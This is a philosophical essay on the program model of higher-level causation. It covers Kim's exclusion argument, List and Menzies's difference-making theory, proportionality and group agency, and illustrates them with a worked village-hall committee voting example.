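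The Macdonalds overstate this when they say that the program model requires that the effect would not have occurred without the programming property. Pettit's conditions don't include this requirement, and they shouldn't, because a flask would have broken even without the programming property if someone had been standing by to smash it. But in ordinary cases the effect would not have occurred without that property, so the objection is a good one. Jackson and Pettit can say that the unemployment rate is not efficacious only if they think that causes must produce their effects, and that it isn't enough for the effects to depend on them. Someone who thinks that dependence is enough, as List and Menzies do in their answer to Kim, has no reason to make Jackson and Pettit's initial concession.

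Jackson and Pettit could give up the claim that programming properties are never efficacious and keep everything they say about what such properties ensure. The program model would then describe one way in which higher-level properties are causes. But they would lose their simple reply to Kim, which accepts that only the lower-level property produces the effect.

### Is it enough that any realizer would have done?

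Kim's exclusion argument challenges the causal relevance of higher-level properties because their lower-level realizers seem to make them redundant. To answer it, the program model has to show that higher-level properties are causally relevant, not just useful to mention. It is not obvious which part of the model could show this.

A property is not causally relevant just because its actual realizer produced the effect, since the opacity of the aluminium ladder meets that standard. Nor is it enough that citing the property gives us information, because the barometer does that too. The most promising test is whether the effect would have been the same however the property had been realized, but passing it is neither necessary nor sufficient for relevance.

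Suppose the ladder that touched the power line conducted electricity and weighed less than 10 kg. Any ladder with this combined property would have killed the man, so the property programs for his death, even though the weight is irrelevant. We could repair the test by asking whether part of the property would guarantee the death on its own. Conductivity alone would guarantee it, so the weight is superfluous. This repair is sensible, but it adds a comparison between properties that Pettit's conditions do not contain.

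Suppose a man smokes 20 cigarettes a day for 40 years and develops lung cancer. His doctor explains the cancer by his smoking. By Jackson and Pettit's test, the habit is not efficacious, because it contributes to the cancer only if particular cigarettes do, so it can be relevant only by programming for the cancer. But most lifelong smokers never get lung cancer, so most of the ways he could have had the habit would not have led to cancer. The model therefore seems to imply that his smoking is irrelevant to his cancer.

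Jackson and Pettit could say that smoking programs for a high rate of cancer among thousands of smokers, just as the rise in unemployment programs for about 600 thefts but not for any one person's theft. That explains the rate well, but the doctor wasn't explaining the rate. Jackson and Pettit could also relax the standard and count any property that makes the effect more probable. Smoking would then count as relevant, but the ladder's opacity may count again too. So programming, as Pettit defines it, is a good guide to relevance in cases like the boiling flask, but not a definition of relevance.

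None of this shows that the model fails as an answer to Kim on its own terms. Jackson and Pettit accept that the intention doesn't cause the reach, and deny that explanations must cite causes. But they then need another account of what makes a property relevant, and the test of different realizers gives the wrong answer about the smoker.

### Levels and orders

Bliss and Fernandez, in *Program explanation and higher-order properties*, ask whether the program model can explain the autonomy of the special sciences, meaning the ability of sciences such as psychology and economics to give explanations that physics could not simply replace. They conclude that it can for explanations that cite higher-level properties, but not for most of those that cite higher-order properties, and that Jackson and Pettit overlook this distinction.

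Philosophers draw this distinction in more than one way. On a common version, which Kim used, a higher-level property belongs to a whole because of its parts, as a temperature belongs to a flask of water. A higher-order property is the property of having some property or other that meets a certain condition. Solubility is an example. A sugar lump is soluble if it has some property F such that anything with F dissolves when placed in water:

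∃F (Fx ∧ ∀y ((Fy ∧ y is placed in water) → y dissolves)).

The lump's molecular structure is such an F. The structure and the solubility belong to the same thing, the lump, so there is no step from parts to whole. (Logicians use "higher-order" differently, for properties of properties. In their sense, being a colour is a higher-order property, because it is redness that is a colour, and solubility is not one.)

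Solubility raises the same problem as fragility. It programs for the lump's dissolving, but only because the formula guarantees this. Bliss and Fernandez are right that a model covering both kinds of property does not by itself explain why only some of these properties support a science of their own. But a higher-order property with a wider role, such as a desire, can still be informative.

Kim himself thought that the exclusion argument applied between orders and not between levels. In *Mind in a Physical World*, he noted that a table with a mass of 10 kg has powers that none of its parts has. It can break a shelf that would hold any one of its legs. Likewise, a city with 10,000 unemployed people can exhaust an insurance fund that any one of them would barely touch. Here Kim grants social properties more causal power than Jackson and Pettit do. By their test, an unemployment rate of 10%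 adds nothing to what the joblessness of the particular people who make it up, taken together, already does.

Some social properties are higher-level, such as a country's unemployment rate or the fact that most of its people live in cities. Others, such as being money, are closer to higher-order properties. In prisoner-of-war camps, cigarettes served as money because they had features that made prisoners willing to accept them in exchange. Coins and banknotes have different features that make people willing to accept them.

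Group attitudes seem to belong on both sides. Suppose a company decides to close a cannery if at least four of its seven directors vote to do so. Sixty-four combinations of votes would produce this result, and the board has the property of having a majority for closure because of its members. But if we also say that the company *intends* to close the cannery, we may mean that it is in some state or other that leads it to give notice to the workers, sell the machines and turn down new orders. That is a higher-order property of the company. If Bliss and Fernandez are right, the model supports the explanation by the vote more securely than the explanation by the intention, unless the role of the intention provides information that the vote does not.

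### Is the model new?

Mariam Thalos thinks that Jackson and Pettit make no important progress on the standing of the social sciences alongside physics. In *A modest proposal for interpreting structural explanations*, she proposes a more modest approach. It resembles an earlier one that Jackson and Pettit had criticized, but she argues that their criticism does not apply to her version.

Her charge is plausible about production, since the program model, like Kim's account of supervenient causation, leaves all the producing to lower-level properties. The model adds the requirement that other realizers would have had the same effect. Whether this is an important advance on Thalos's problem depends on what a legitimate science needs. The model gives sociology no more causes of its own than Kim's account did, but it does give sociology something to study if a science only needs to discover facts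 about what would have happened in other circumstances.

### Which objections reach the explanatory claim?

Kim and the Macdonalds object to Jackson and Pettit for opposite reasons. Kim thinks they claim too much for properties that produce nothing, while the Macdonalds think they concede too much, since the instance of a realized property is as efficacious as its realizer. Even if either objection succeeded, the boiling flask would still have been almost certain to crack, whichever molecule struck first. The dispute is about whether a programming property should be called a cause, which depends largely on whether causing means producing. The Pong example also bears on this question, but it affects the explanatory claim only if the model cannot distinguish a realized property from a mere sign, and Pettit's first condition does distinguish them.

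The examples of the conducting ladder that weighs less than 10 kg and the smoker with lung cancer are stronger objections, because they concern which properties explain. They count against the claim that programming is what makes a property outside basic physics relevant, but not against the weaker claim that some good explanations work by programming. The distinction between levels and orders limits the weaker claim further. It does not affect explanations by temperatures and unemployment rates, but explanations by what a person or a company intends need further defence, because part of their guarantee comes from the meaning of "intends".

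## Are higher-level causes better understood as difference-makers?

List and Menzies see no need to concede, as Jackson and Pettit do, that higher-level properties produce nothing. If causes are difference-makers, a monkey's intention can cause its reach even when the neural firing that realizes the intention does not. In that case, Kim was wrong to assume that the higher-level property is always the one excluded as a cause.

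### The pigeon and the red target

The idea goes back to an example that the philosopher Stephen Yablo published in 1992. Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck only at red things, pecks at a scarlet target. We could say that the target's being red caused her to peck, or that its being scarlet did. As *Proportionality* (2021) explains, Yablo makes two claims about this case. The weaker is that it is better to cite red. The stronger is that the target's being red caused her to peck and its being scarlet did not. Citing only scarlet might suggest that Sophie would have ignored a crimson target.

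Yablo's term for what red has and scarlet lacks is proportionality. A proportional cause contains enough to bring about the effect and nothing superfluous. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* sets out the definition he gave in 1997, which uses the idea of one property screening off a more specific one. Red screens off scarlet because Sophie would still have pecked if the target had been red without being scarlet. (Jackson and Pettit used the phrase for the opposite case, in which a lower-level property leaves a higher-level one with nothing to add.) The definition has two parts:

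- A property is enough for an effect if it screens off all the more specific versions of itself. Red is enough for the pecking, since any shade of red would have done.
- A property is required by an effect if no more general version of it screens it off. Red is required, since a target that was merely brightly coloured might have been green, and Sophie would have ignored it.

Scarlet is not required, because red screens it off. So red is proportional to the pecking and scarlet isn't.

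Yablo thought that a mental property is related to its neural realizers as red is to its shades. List and Menzies do not rely on this comparison. Anything scarlet is red in every possible world, whereas many physicalists think that a neural pattern guarantees an intention only in worlds that resemble ours in certain ways. In *Mental Causation and the Determination Relation*, Menzies argues that Yablo's observations do not have the force he thought they had, but that they suggest a better answer to the exclusion problem, based on contrasts.

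### Two conditions

That answer is the theory of difference-making that List and Menzies published in 2009. The presence of a property F makes a difference to the presence of a property G if and only if both of the following hold:

1. In every relevantly similar possible situation in which F is present, G is present.
2. In every relevantly similar possible situation in which F is absent, G is absent.

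Their drug example illustrates the two conditions. Suppose the drug cures an illness at any regular dose of 150 mg or more, and a patient recovers after taking 150 mg. "He took more than 50 mg" fails the first condition, because 100 mg would not have cured him. "He took exactly 150 mg" fails the second, because 200 mg would also have cured him. Only "he took at least 150 mg" meets both.

The second condition also handles two cases that caused trouble for the program model. It excludes the contraceptive pills, since the man would not have become pregnant without them, and the ladder's being a conductor under 10 kg, since a heavier conductor would also have killed. But it wrongly excludes the boiling of the water as a cause of the flask's cracking when someone is standing by with a hammer, because the flask would have cracked even if the water had stayed cool. List and Menzies set aside cases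 like this, where there is a backup cause. They also consider only deterministic causes, so their account does not yet cover the smoker whose habit usually does not lead to cancer.

Suppose a monkey intends to reach for a piece of fruit. Three neural patterns could realize the intention, and on this occasion the first, N1, does. Situation 4 covers all the ways the monkey might lack the intention.

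| Situation | Intention | Neural pattern | Monkey reaches | Monkey reaches with a tremor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (actual) | present | N1 | yes | yes |
| 2 | present | N2 | yes | no |
| 3 | present | N3 | yes | no |
| 4 | absent | some other | no | no |

Suppose that all four situations count as relevantly similar, and consider the reach first. The monkey reaches in situations 1, 2 and 3, where it has the intention, and does not reach in situation 4, where it lacks the intention, so the intention meets both conditions. N1 meets the first, because the monkey reaches in situation 1, but fails the second, because the monkey also reaches in situations 2 and 3, where N1 is absent. N2 and N3 would fail for the same reason if either had been the actual pattern. So the intention makes a difference to the reach, but none of its realizers does.

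The result reverses in the last column, where only N1 makes the hand tremble. The intention fails the first condition, because in situations 2 and 3 the monkey has the intention but its hand is steady. N1 passes both conditions, since the tremor is present in situation 1 and absent everywhere else. To explain the tremor, we should cite the neural pattern.

### Exclusion in both directions

If causes are difference-makers, the reach is a counterexample to Kim's exclusion principle. N1 is sufficient for the reach, but the intention, which supervenes on N1, is the cause. List and Menzies therefore consider a revised exclusion principle that replaces sufficiency with difference-making. Under this principle, if one property supervenes on a distinct property, the two do not both cause the same effect.

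This principle implies that if the neural pattern makes a difference to the effect, the intention doesn't, as in the case of the tremor. It also implies that if the intention makes a difference, the neural pattern doesn't, as in the case of the reach. List and Menzies call this second implication downwards exclusion. The two are logically equivalent, but the debate about Kim had nearly always concerned the first.

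The revised principle is not always true either. List and Menzies rank possible situations by how closely they resemble the actual one, and test a property by comparing only the closest situations in which it is present with the closest in which it is absent. So far, all four situations in the table have counted as equally close. Suppose instead that the monkey's brain is so settled in its habits that situation 1 is the closest, situations 2 and 3 come next, and situation 4 is the most remote. Then the intention makes a difference to the tremor, because the hand trembles in the closest situation with the intention (1) but not in the closest without it (4). N1 makes a difference too, because the hand is steady in the closest situations without it (2 and 3). A higher-level property and its realizer are now both difference-makers for the same effect.

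In general, List and Menzies prove that an intention and its realizer both make a difference to an action if and only if three things are true:

- The action occurs in all the closest situations in which the agent has the intention.
- It doesn't occur in any of the closest situations in which the agent lacks the intention.
- It doesn't occur in any of the closest situations without the realizer in which the agent still has the intention.

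When the third requirement holds, the link between intention and action is realization-sensitive, because any small change in how the brain realizes the intention would prevent the action. The link is realization-insensitive if the action would still occur after at least some such changes. A higher-level cause excludes its realizer exactly when its link to the effect is realization-insensitive. Whether it does so depends on the effect as well as the cause. Weslake imagines that his intention to dial a phone number makes him dial and also makes his hand shake. With a slightly different neural pattern he would still have dialled, but his hand would have been steady. His intention therefore excludes the neural pattern as a cause of the dialling but not of the shaking.

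List and Menzies think that most causal claims in psychology and the social sciences are realization-insensitive, because people expect a causal claim to hold up under small changes of circumstance. In an example they borrow from David Lewis, he writes a strong reference that gets someone a job. The candidate who would otherwise have got it moves to a distant city, marries there and has children, and one of her descendants dies. Without the letter, that descendant would never have existed. But we wouldn't say that the letter caused the death, because many small changes, such as her leaving a party earlier and never meeting her husband, would have broken the connection. Small changes usually wouldn't break the connection between shooting someone at point-blank range and that person's death.

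If this is right, downwards exclusion is common and intentions regularly exclude the neural patterns that realize them. Kim's causal inheritance principle, which gives an intention the powers of its realizer, would be a poor guide to causes. But Weslake points out that List and Menzies can accept that every event with a sufficient cause has a sufficient physical cause, but must deny that every event with a cause has a physical cause. They must also deny that whatever is causally sufficient for an effect is a cause of it. Most people would be surprised to hear that the firing of the monkey's neurons did not cause its arm to move.

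### Difference-making and programming

In his 2017 reply to List and Menzies, Pettit treats a difference-maker as a programming property whose absence also programs for the effect's not happening. The target's being scarlet programs for Sophie's peck, because she would have pecked at any scarlet target, but its not being scarlet doesn't program for her ignoring it. The target's being red programs for her peck, and its not being red does program for her ignoring it.

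Taken alone, the difference-making theory seems to treat a realizer as no more relevant than a property that is too abstract. For example, the monkey's intending to do something or other fails the first condition for causing the reach, because the intention might be to scratch. N1 fails the second condition. The theory counts neither as a cause, and it has no further category for N1. But N1 moved the monkey's arm, and it seems absurd to treat it as no more relevant than a property that could as easily have led to a scratch.

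To avoid this result, List and Menzies can say that N1 is causally sufficient for the reach but not a difference-maker. Their view then comes close to the program model, in which a lower-level property suffices for the effect and a higher-level property ensures that some such property is present. Part of Kim's challenge also survives, since he can ask what the intention contributes if N1 was already enough. Pettit answers that the intention programs for the reach. He considers this a simpler way to deal with Kim, and it doesn't require us to deny that neurons cause movements.

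List and Menzies have a good answer to the first part of this. They say from the start that N1 is causally sufficient, and their own conditions distinguish a property that contains too much from one that contains too little, because N1 passes the first condition and the abstract property doesn't.

They answer the second part by denying that sufficiency is a kind of causal work. Kim's challenge assumes that N1 *produces* the reach, but they complain that nobody has explained what producing is. Kim took the notion from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who treated it as basic. If producing an effect means only that the effect would follow in a wide range of circumstances, then the man's pills produce his not being pregnant. Randomized experiments, by contrast, test for difference-making, and we rely on it when we try to control an outcome. The complaint about producing applies to Pettit too,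 since he defines programming partly by saying that the actual realizer "gives rise to" the effect.

But the example of the pills also counts against List and Menzies. The pills and N1 fail the same condition, because each effect would have occurred anyway, yet the neurons moved the arm and the pills did nothing. List and Menzies need to account for this difference, and could say that N1 realizes a property that makes a difference, while taking pills realizes nothing that makes a difference to whether a man becomes pregnant. But the neurons would then have a role in the reach only because they realize the intention, which reverses Kim's understanding of the relation.

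Weslake's solution is more direct. He thinks List and Menzies ask too much of a cause when they require the effect to be absent in all the relevant alternatives. Suppose a plant dies because nobody watered it. It would have lived with a moderate amount of water, but died if someone had drowned it. By the second condition, the lack of water made no difference, since the plant also dies in one of the alternatives. Weslake would require only that the effect be absent in *some* alternative. N1 then counts as a cause of the reach, because the monkey doesn't reach in situation 4. Intending something or other still doesn't count, because it wouldn't ensure the reach.

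On this view the intention and N1 are both causes, and so are the target's being red and its being scarlet. Yablo's weaker claim still holds as a claim about explanation. We learn more about when Sophie pecks from hearing that the target is red than from hearing that it is scarlet, and saying that scarlet caused the peck misleadingly suggests that another shade of red would not have. Causes at different levels then don't compete, and physical events still have physical causes. The view also makes proportionality the only reason to prefer higher-level explanations.

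### Which alternatives count?

On the difference-making theory, what counts as a difference-maker depends on which situations we treat as close. Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, imagines that scientists put a crimson disk and a blue disk in a box, take one out at random and show it to Sophie. They draw the crimson one, and she pecks. If the disk had not been crimson, it would have been blue, and she would not have pecked. So by List and Menzies's conditions, the disk's being crimson makes a difference. But Jäger thinks the exact shade is as superfluous here as it was before, and that the contents of the box shouldn't change this. Similarly, Weslake finds our judgement that red explains the peck equally firm whether or not we suppose that the target would otherwise have been another shade of red.

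To solve this problem, Jäger adds a condition inspired by Yablo. For a property to be a cause, the effect must disappear if we remove that property but keep any more general property that it guarantees. Crimson guarantees red, but Sophie would still have pecked at a red disk that wasn't crimson, so crimson fails. Jäger's version of the theory makes the revised exclusion principle true after all, while keeping intentions as causes. However, red guarantees other general properties too, such as being either red or attached to a worm. Sophie pecks at worms, so she would also peck at a target that had a worm attached but wasn't red, and red would fail too. To prevent this, Jäger has to rule out "badly disjunctive" properties, which are much less natural than the properties they combine.

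Franklin-Hall (2016) argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* that the same difficulty arises for theories of explanation built on James Woodward's account of causation. Woodward treats causes as variables, and a variable can be anything with at least two values. Franklin-Hall therefore compares two explanations of Sophie's peck. One says that the target was scarlet rather than cyan, and the other that it was red rather than not red. Both pair one value with pecking and the other with not pecking. Woodward's statement of proportionality requires only this, so it gives no reason to prefer the explanation that cites red.

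Franklin-Hall objects that if we prefer red because it covers more of the circumstances in which Sophie would peck, we should prefer much broader explanations too. Suppose that Sophie also pecks when someone gives her food, tickles her chin or stimulates her cerebellum. Then the best explanation would be that she was shown a red target, or given food, or tickled, or stimulated. By the same reasoning, an ecologist explaining why there are few rabbits in a wood should say that the foxes multiplied, or there was a flood, or hunters came, or the rabbits caught influenza, or an earthquake buried their warrens. Nobody explains things this way, because we would learn so little about what actually happened.

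Preferring causal links that depend on few background conditions doesn't help either. The link between red targets and pecking needs good light, and the link between food and pecking needs moving air, so the long list needs more conditions than red alone. But we can write the conditions into the list, so that it includes a red target in good light, food in moving air, and so on. The resulting variable has one value whenever Sophie would peck and another whenever she wouldn't. Its link to pecking depends on no background conditions, yet it explains hardly anything. Franklin-Hall compares this to the doctor in Molière who says that opium makes people sleepy because it has the power to cause sleep.

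List and Menzies consider only the presence and absence of a property, so they don't have to compare scarlet with cyan in particular. But the long list is still a problem for them, because there is no choice of situations on which red meets their conditions and "red or tickled" doesn't. If no relevantly similar situation includes tickling, the two properties are present in exactly the same situations, so either both meet the conditions or neither does. If some situation includes tickling with a green target, red fails the second condition, because Sophie pecks without it, while "red or tickled" meets both conditions.

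*Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* answers the first half of Franklin-Hall's challenge with a machine learning method called causal feature learning. Chalupka and colleagues developed it to find out which large-scale features of an image, such as a red traffic light, cause a given behaviour. The method groups together all the detailed states that would have the same effect on the behaviour if we brought them about. It divides the circle of hues into red and not red, because every red hue makes Sophie peck and no other hue does. This is better than a division into scarlet and cyan because it is more informative. If we know that all and only red targets make her peck, we can infer what she'll do with a scarlet or a cyan one, but we can't infer the general fact from those two cases.

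The method also works with probabilities, which the original theory left out. If everyone who loses a job is equally likely to steal, the expected number of extra thefts is the same no matter who loses their job, so the number of job losses is a good variable. If young tenants are much more likely to steal than older people with savings, the method would treat job losses in the two groups separately.

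But we have to choose the range of states before we can group them. The method picks out red because we gave it only hues. If we add food, tickling and stimulation, it will group them with the red targets, since they all have the same effect, and we will get Franklin-Hall's long list again. She considers several ways of limiting the choice. We could allow only the variables that scientists already use, but then philosophers would be reporting scientific practice without explaining it. We could require variables to stand for natural properties, as Jäger does in effect, although it's hard to say which properties are natural without again copying the sciences. Or we could follow the philosopher John Campbell and prefer variables that people can control. We can change what someone does by talking to her, but not by adjusting her neurons one at a time. This preference suits ministers who want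 to reduce theft, but a star's temperature explains its colour even though nobody can change that temperature.

On Pettit's model we don't have to choose, because several properties can program for one effect without competing. The target's being scarlet, its being red and its being red or tickled all program for Sophie's peck. For the same reason, the model gives us no reason to cite red rather than the other two.

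## When do a group's attitudes program for what its members do?

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Pettit argue that some groups, such as companies, courts and churches, have beliefs and goals of their own. They use the program model to explain how these attitudes can affect what happens. A company can't sign a lease unless some person signs it, but on their account, the company's attitudes and organization ensure that some member will sign on its behalf, much as the temperature of boiling water ensures that some molecule will crack the flask.

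List's *Group agency and social ontology* describes the position that good social science often has to ascribe beliefs and goals to groups as well as to individuals, even though group agency has individualistic foundations. Both claims can be true only if a group's attitude can depend entirely on its members and still explain something that their own attitudes to the same question do not. We can test whether this is possible by working through every decision a small committee could make.

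### Sixty-four ways to vote

Three trustees, Joan, Owen and Nadia, run a village hall. They vote on two propositions:

- p: the roof needs replacing.
- q: the hall can afford a new roof.

They agree that they should replace the roof exactly when both propositions are true. Call the conclusion r. The trustees don't vote on r itself. The committee accepts r if a majority accepts p and a majority accepts q, and rejects it otherwise. If it accepts r, one of them signs a contract with a roofer, and if it rejects r, nobody does. Suppose that they all vote honestly, and that each personally accepts r only if he or she accepts both p and q. The vote might go like this:

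| | p | q | Personal view of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joan | yes | yes | accepts |
| Owen | yes | no | rejects |
| Nadia | no | yes | rejects |
| Majority | yes | yes | rejects |

The committee accepts r, although two of its three members think r is false.

Each trustee casts two votes, so there are 2^6 = 64 possible vote profiles, or complete lists of who voted for what. Four of the eight ways to vote on p contain a majority in favour, and the same goes for q, so the committee accepts r in 4 × 4 = 16 profiles. We can sort all 64 by how many trustees personally accept r:

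| Trustees who accept r | Profiles in which the committee accepts r | Profiles in which it rejects r |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 21 |
| 0 | 0 | 27 |

Most of the trustees accept r in ten profiles, and the committee accepts r in all ten, because two people who accept both p and q make a majority for each. So the fact that most trustees believe r programs for somebody's signing the contract. But it isn't a difference-maker, since somebody also signs in six profiles in which most trustees don't believe r. The committee's accepting r both programs for the signing and is a difference-maker, since somebody signs in all 16 profiles in which the committee accepts r and nobody signs in the other 48.

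List and Menzies compare only the closest situations, so this result may depend on counting all 64 profiles as equally close. Suppose we instead measure closeness by how many votes would have to change. If Joan and Owen vote for both p and q and Nadia votes against both, the majority for r ends if Joan or Owen changes one vote. Any such change also makes the committee reject r, so the belief of most trustees makes a difference in this profile. The same is true in three of the ten profiles in which most trustees accept r. In the other seven, some of the closest changes end the majority for r without changing the committee's decision. The committee's acceptance makes a difference in all 16 profiles in which it accepts r, however we measure closeness, because somebody signs exactly when the committee accepts r.

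The row for one trustee covers the 27 profiles in which exactly one trustee accepts r. The committee accepts r in six of them and rejects it in the other 21. So we can't work out the committee's attitude to r from the trustees' attitudes to r, although we can work it out from their votes on p and q. List and Pettit conclude that a group's attitudes supervene on its members' attitudes taken together, and not one question at a time. With a third condition, such as that the council will give permission, the committee can accept r although none of its members does. This happens when each trustee rejects a different condition, so that every condition passes by two votes to one.

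The votes and the chair's announcement that the motion has passed are both earlier causes of the signing. The committee's accepting r is not a further cause in that sequence, because it consists in the votes, given the rule for counting them, just as an unemployment rate consists in the joblessness of particular people. The votes produce the signing, and any of the other 15 profiles would also have produced one. This fits Pettit's 2017 definition of programming, provided that the chair counts correctly. If she often miscounted, many of the 16 profiles would not lead to a signing, and her announcement would explain the signing better.

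### What the member adds

Suppose that the hall employs a clerk, who asks the trustees to sign in an order she draws by lot. Each trustee has a 10% chance of failing to sign when she asks, perhaps because of illness or forgetfulness, and she then asks the next. The chance that somebody signs is

1 − 0.1^3 = 99.9%.

Suppose that Joan signs. If she hadn't, there would still have been a 99% chance that one of the others would sign. Once the committee has accepted r, somebody will almost certainly sign, but the chance that it will be Joan is only about one in three.

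For Pettit, the group makes the difference to how resilient a type of act is, such as a trustee's signing the contract, while the individual makes the difference to whether that person does it. This suits his interest in shared responsibility, because he can hold a company responsible for a harmful act without excusing the employee who carried it out. Joan could have refused to sign, even though somebody else would then probably have signed.

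The division depends on how easily others can replace the person who acts. If the hall's bank accepted only Joan's signature, the chance of a signed contract would be 90% with her and zero without her. She would then make the difference to whether anybody signed as well as to who did. Many organizations give some powers to a single officer, and in those cases the fact that the officer carried out the group's decision doesn't show that the group made the act resilient.

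### Resilience

An outcome is resilient to the extent that it would still have come about if circumstances had been different in various ways. Pettit thinks that this is something to explain in its own right, and he made it the subject of *Resilience as the explanandum of social theory* (2009). (An explanandum is whatever an explanation is meant to explain.)

Pettit gave an illustration in a 1995 paper about self-interest. A ball rolls in a straight line between two rows of posts, which would push it back on course if anything knocked it sideways. Nothing does, so the ball never touches them. The ball rolls straight because of its inertia, not the posts, but the posts explain why it would have rolled straight even in a gust of wind. Pettit used the example to defend economists who explain people's habits by self-interest. A shopkeeper may be polite to customers out of habit, without thinking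 about profit. If rudeness became more profitable, though, she might start to think about profit and change her manner. Her self-interest explains why she stays polite, even on days when it plays no part in making her polite.

The posts do not program for the ball's straight path, because nothing about them produces it. So a thing can explain an outcome's resilience without programming for the outcome. In the village hall, Owen's willingness to sign is like one of the posts if Joan signs when the clerk asks her. The committee's acceptance of r does more than explain the outcome's resilience, because the votes that realize it led to Joan's signing and would have led to Owen's if she had not signed.

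Two outcomes can come about in exactly the same way and still differ in resilience, as the cracks in the hotter and cooler flasks could. In a second hall, the clerk might ask Joan to sign and never check whether she has. If Joan signs, her signature may come about just as it did in the first hall, but the chance that anybody would sign was only 90%. To discover the difference, we would have to ask what the clerk would have done if Joan had been ill, or check the records for a time when she was. Pettit separates the two explanations because, however well we explain why Joan signed, we may still not know whether the hall was lucky to get its contract.

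Explaining the resilience of the signing by the committee's acceptance of r may seem empty, because to say that the acceptance programs for the signing is already to say that somebody would have signed under many different circumstances. We explain why somebody would have signed by describing the clerk's list, the trustees' willingness to stand in for one another and the reliable count of votes. That is a good reason for List and Pettit to cite the group's organization along with its attitudes. The committee also differs from the boiling flask in that Owen would have signed because Joan had not, whereas no molecule would have been making up for the failure of another.

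The signing can be resilient even if the decision was not. In the profile where Joan alone accepts r, p and q each get two votes, and if any one of those four votes had changed, the committee would have rejected r and the hall would have kept its old roof. If all three trustees vote for both propositions, no single change would alter the result. Once the committee has accepted r, the signing is equally secure in both cases.

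### Why programming doesn't make a group an agent

Many properties program for what a group's members do without being attitudes of the group. Suppose a neighbourhood is so densely populated that its residents own 5,000 cars and have 4,000 legal parking spaces. Some resident or other will almost certainly park illegally tonight. Similarly, when the price of coffee beans doubles, some café owners or other will switch to cheaper beans. The density and the price program for these acts, but neither is a belief or desire of a group. List and Pettit therefore need conditions for agency as well as the program model.

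They require an agent to have representational states, which depict how things are, and motivational states, which specify how things are to be. It must also be able to process these states and act on its surroundings when those surroundings fall short of what it is motivated to bring about. Their example is a small robot that moves around a table, registers where the cylinders are and which have fallen, and sets the fallen ones upright. This standard is fairly low, and it doesn't require the members of a group agent to be human, so a collective of AI agents might also meet it.

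The neighbourhood clearly fails. If a week goes by without any illegal parking, nothing in the neighbourhood registers the change or works to reverse it. A market is harder to exclude. When coffee runs short, its price rises and people buy less, which looks like the correction of a shortage. If the government caps the price, people may trade illegally at a higher one, so the correction happens in another way. But each trader pursues their own profit, and the market has no further state that specifies how much coffee people should have and combines with information about the harvest to produce action. The village hall does have states that combine in this way. The committee aims to keep the building usable, accepts that the roof needs replacing and that the hall can pay, and instructs a trustee to sign.

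List and Pettit also expect an agent's attitudes to meet standards of rationality, at least under favourable conditions. Its beliefs should fit the evidence and one another, and it should act as its attitudes require. Majority voting can't guarantee this. If the trustees in the first table had also voted on r, the committee would have accepted p and accepted q but rejected "p and q". Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts with several judges and called it the doctrinal paradox. Pettit calls the general version the discursive dilemma.

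In 2002, List and Pettit proved that changing the voting rule doesn't remove the problem. For propositions connected like p, q and "p and q", no rule can do all of the following:

- accept any combination of votes from members who are each consistent;
- always give the group a consistent and complete set of judgments;
- treat all the members alike;
- decide every proposition in the same way, by looking only at the members' judgments on that proposition.

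The hall gives up the last of these requirements, since it decides r by the votes on p and q. A committee that let Joan decide everything would give up the third. *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, an article critical of Pettit's theory, describes the choice as one between two demands on a group, that its views reflect those of its members and that its views be rational to hold together. According to the article, Pettit's key claim is that certain kinds of groups will face overwhelming pressure to put rationality first, even if they adopt views that many or all of their members reject. The hall's trustees could face such pressure. If they tell the roofer that the hall needs a roof, can afford one and doesn't want one, he can't plan his work, and they can't tell donors what they will do with the money.

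These conditions matter to the program model because they determine how much we learn from citing the group's attitude. Suppose only Joan personally accepts r, and a month later the trustees discuss a new kitchen, which the hall can't afford as well as a roof. If they went by their own opinions about the roof, two of the three would see no reason to save the money for it, and they might choose the kitchen. But if the committee treats its acceptance of r as settled, it will turn down the kitchen, cancel June's bookings and put up scaffolding. Its acceptance of r explains all of this, while the opinions of most trustees would lead us to expect the opposite. The committee's attitude therefore has the kind of wide role that makes a desire more informative than fragility. We also learn more from it than from the vote alone, because the vote doesn't settle whether the committee will stand by its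 decision.

If the committee reopened the question every month and signed or cancelled contracts according to the latest vote, "the committee accepts r" would still program for the signing. But it would be little more than a name for the result of a vote. Pettit seems to think of group agency as having several parts, since Pettit (2023) distinguishes five elements of it, beginning with one that concerns purposes. A group may have some of the elements and lack others, and the program model can apply to it in either case. The model establishes that citing a group's property can explain what members do, and the conditions for agency tell us whether that property is an attitude. (Whether an attitude that depends on votes and a rule has a lesser standing than the attitudes of the members is a further question.)

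### When the group's attitude explains nothing

Whether a group's attitudes program for what its members do depends on the group. The simplest failure is a resolution that nobody carries out. Suppose the hall has no clerk and each trustee assumes that one of the others will sign. If each independently has a 10% chance of signing without being asked, the chance that anybody will sign is 1 − 0.9^3, or about 27%. The committee's acceptance of r then comes nowhere near ensuring that somebody will act on it.

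A rogue member creates the opposite problem. Suppose the committee rejects r, but Owen signs in its name anyway because he is convinced that the hall will be ruined without a new roof. The roofer has no reason to doubt him. If trustees often do this, the committee's rejection of r doesn't ensure that nobody will sign, so accepting r is no longer a difference-maker, even if it still programs for a signing. If they all depart from the minutes in the same way year after year, we may have to conclude that the minutes don't record what the hall really aims to do.

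Dishonest voting can remove the difference between the committee's attitude and its members'. In the profile where only Joan accepts r, Owen believes that the roof needs replacing but that the hall can't afford it. If he cares more about stopping the project than about recording his opinion on p, he can vote against p, which then fails by two votes to one. Nadia could stop the project by voting against q. If every trustee who rejects r votes against both p and q, the committee accepts r in only ten of the 64 combinations of honest opinions, the ones in which most trustees accept r. The belief of most trustees would then be a difference-maker too, and we would learn nothing about r from the committee's acceptance of it that we couldn't learn by polling the trustees on r. List and Pettit's best examples therefore need members who vote honestly on each question, even when they dislike the conclusion.

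One member may also have so much power that the others' votes don't matter. If the rules say that the committee accepts whatever Joan accepts, it still accepts r in 16 profiles, but now they are the 16 in which Joan votes for both p and q. The committee's acceptance still makes a difference to whether somebody signs, but so does Joan's, and neither occurs without the other. Pettit calls the view that groups are agents only in this sense redundant realism. *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* recounts that he directs the charge at accounts on which a group merely authorizes a few people to speak for everyone. Such a group has attitudes, but we can always refer to the spokespeople's attitudes instead.

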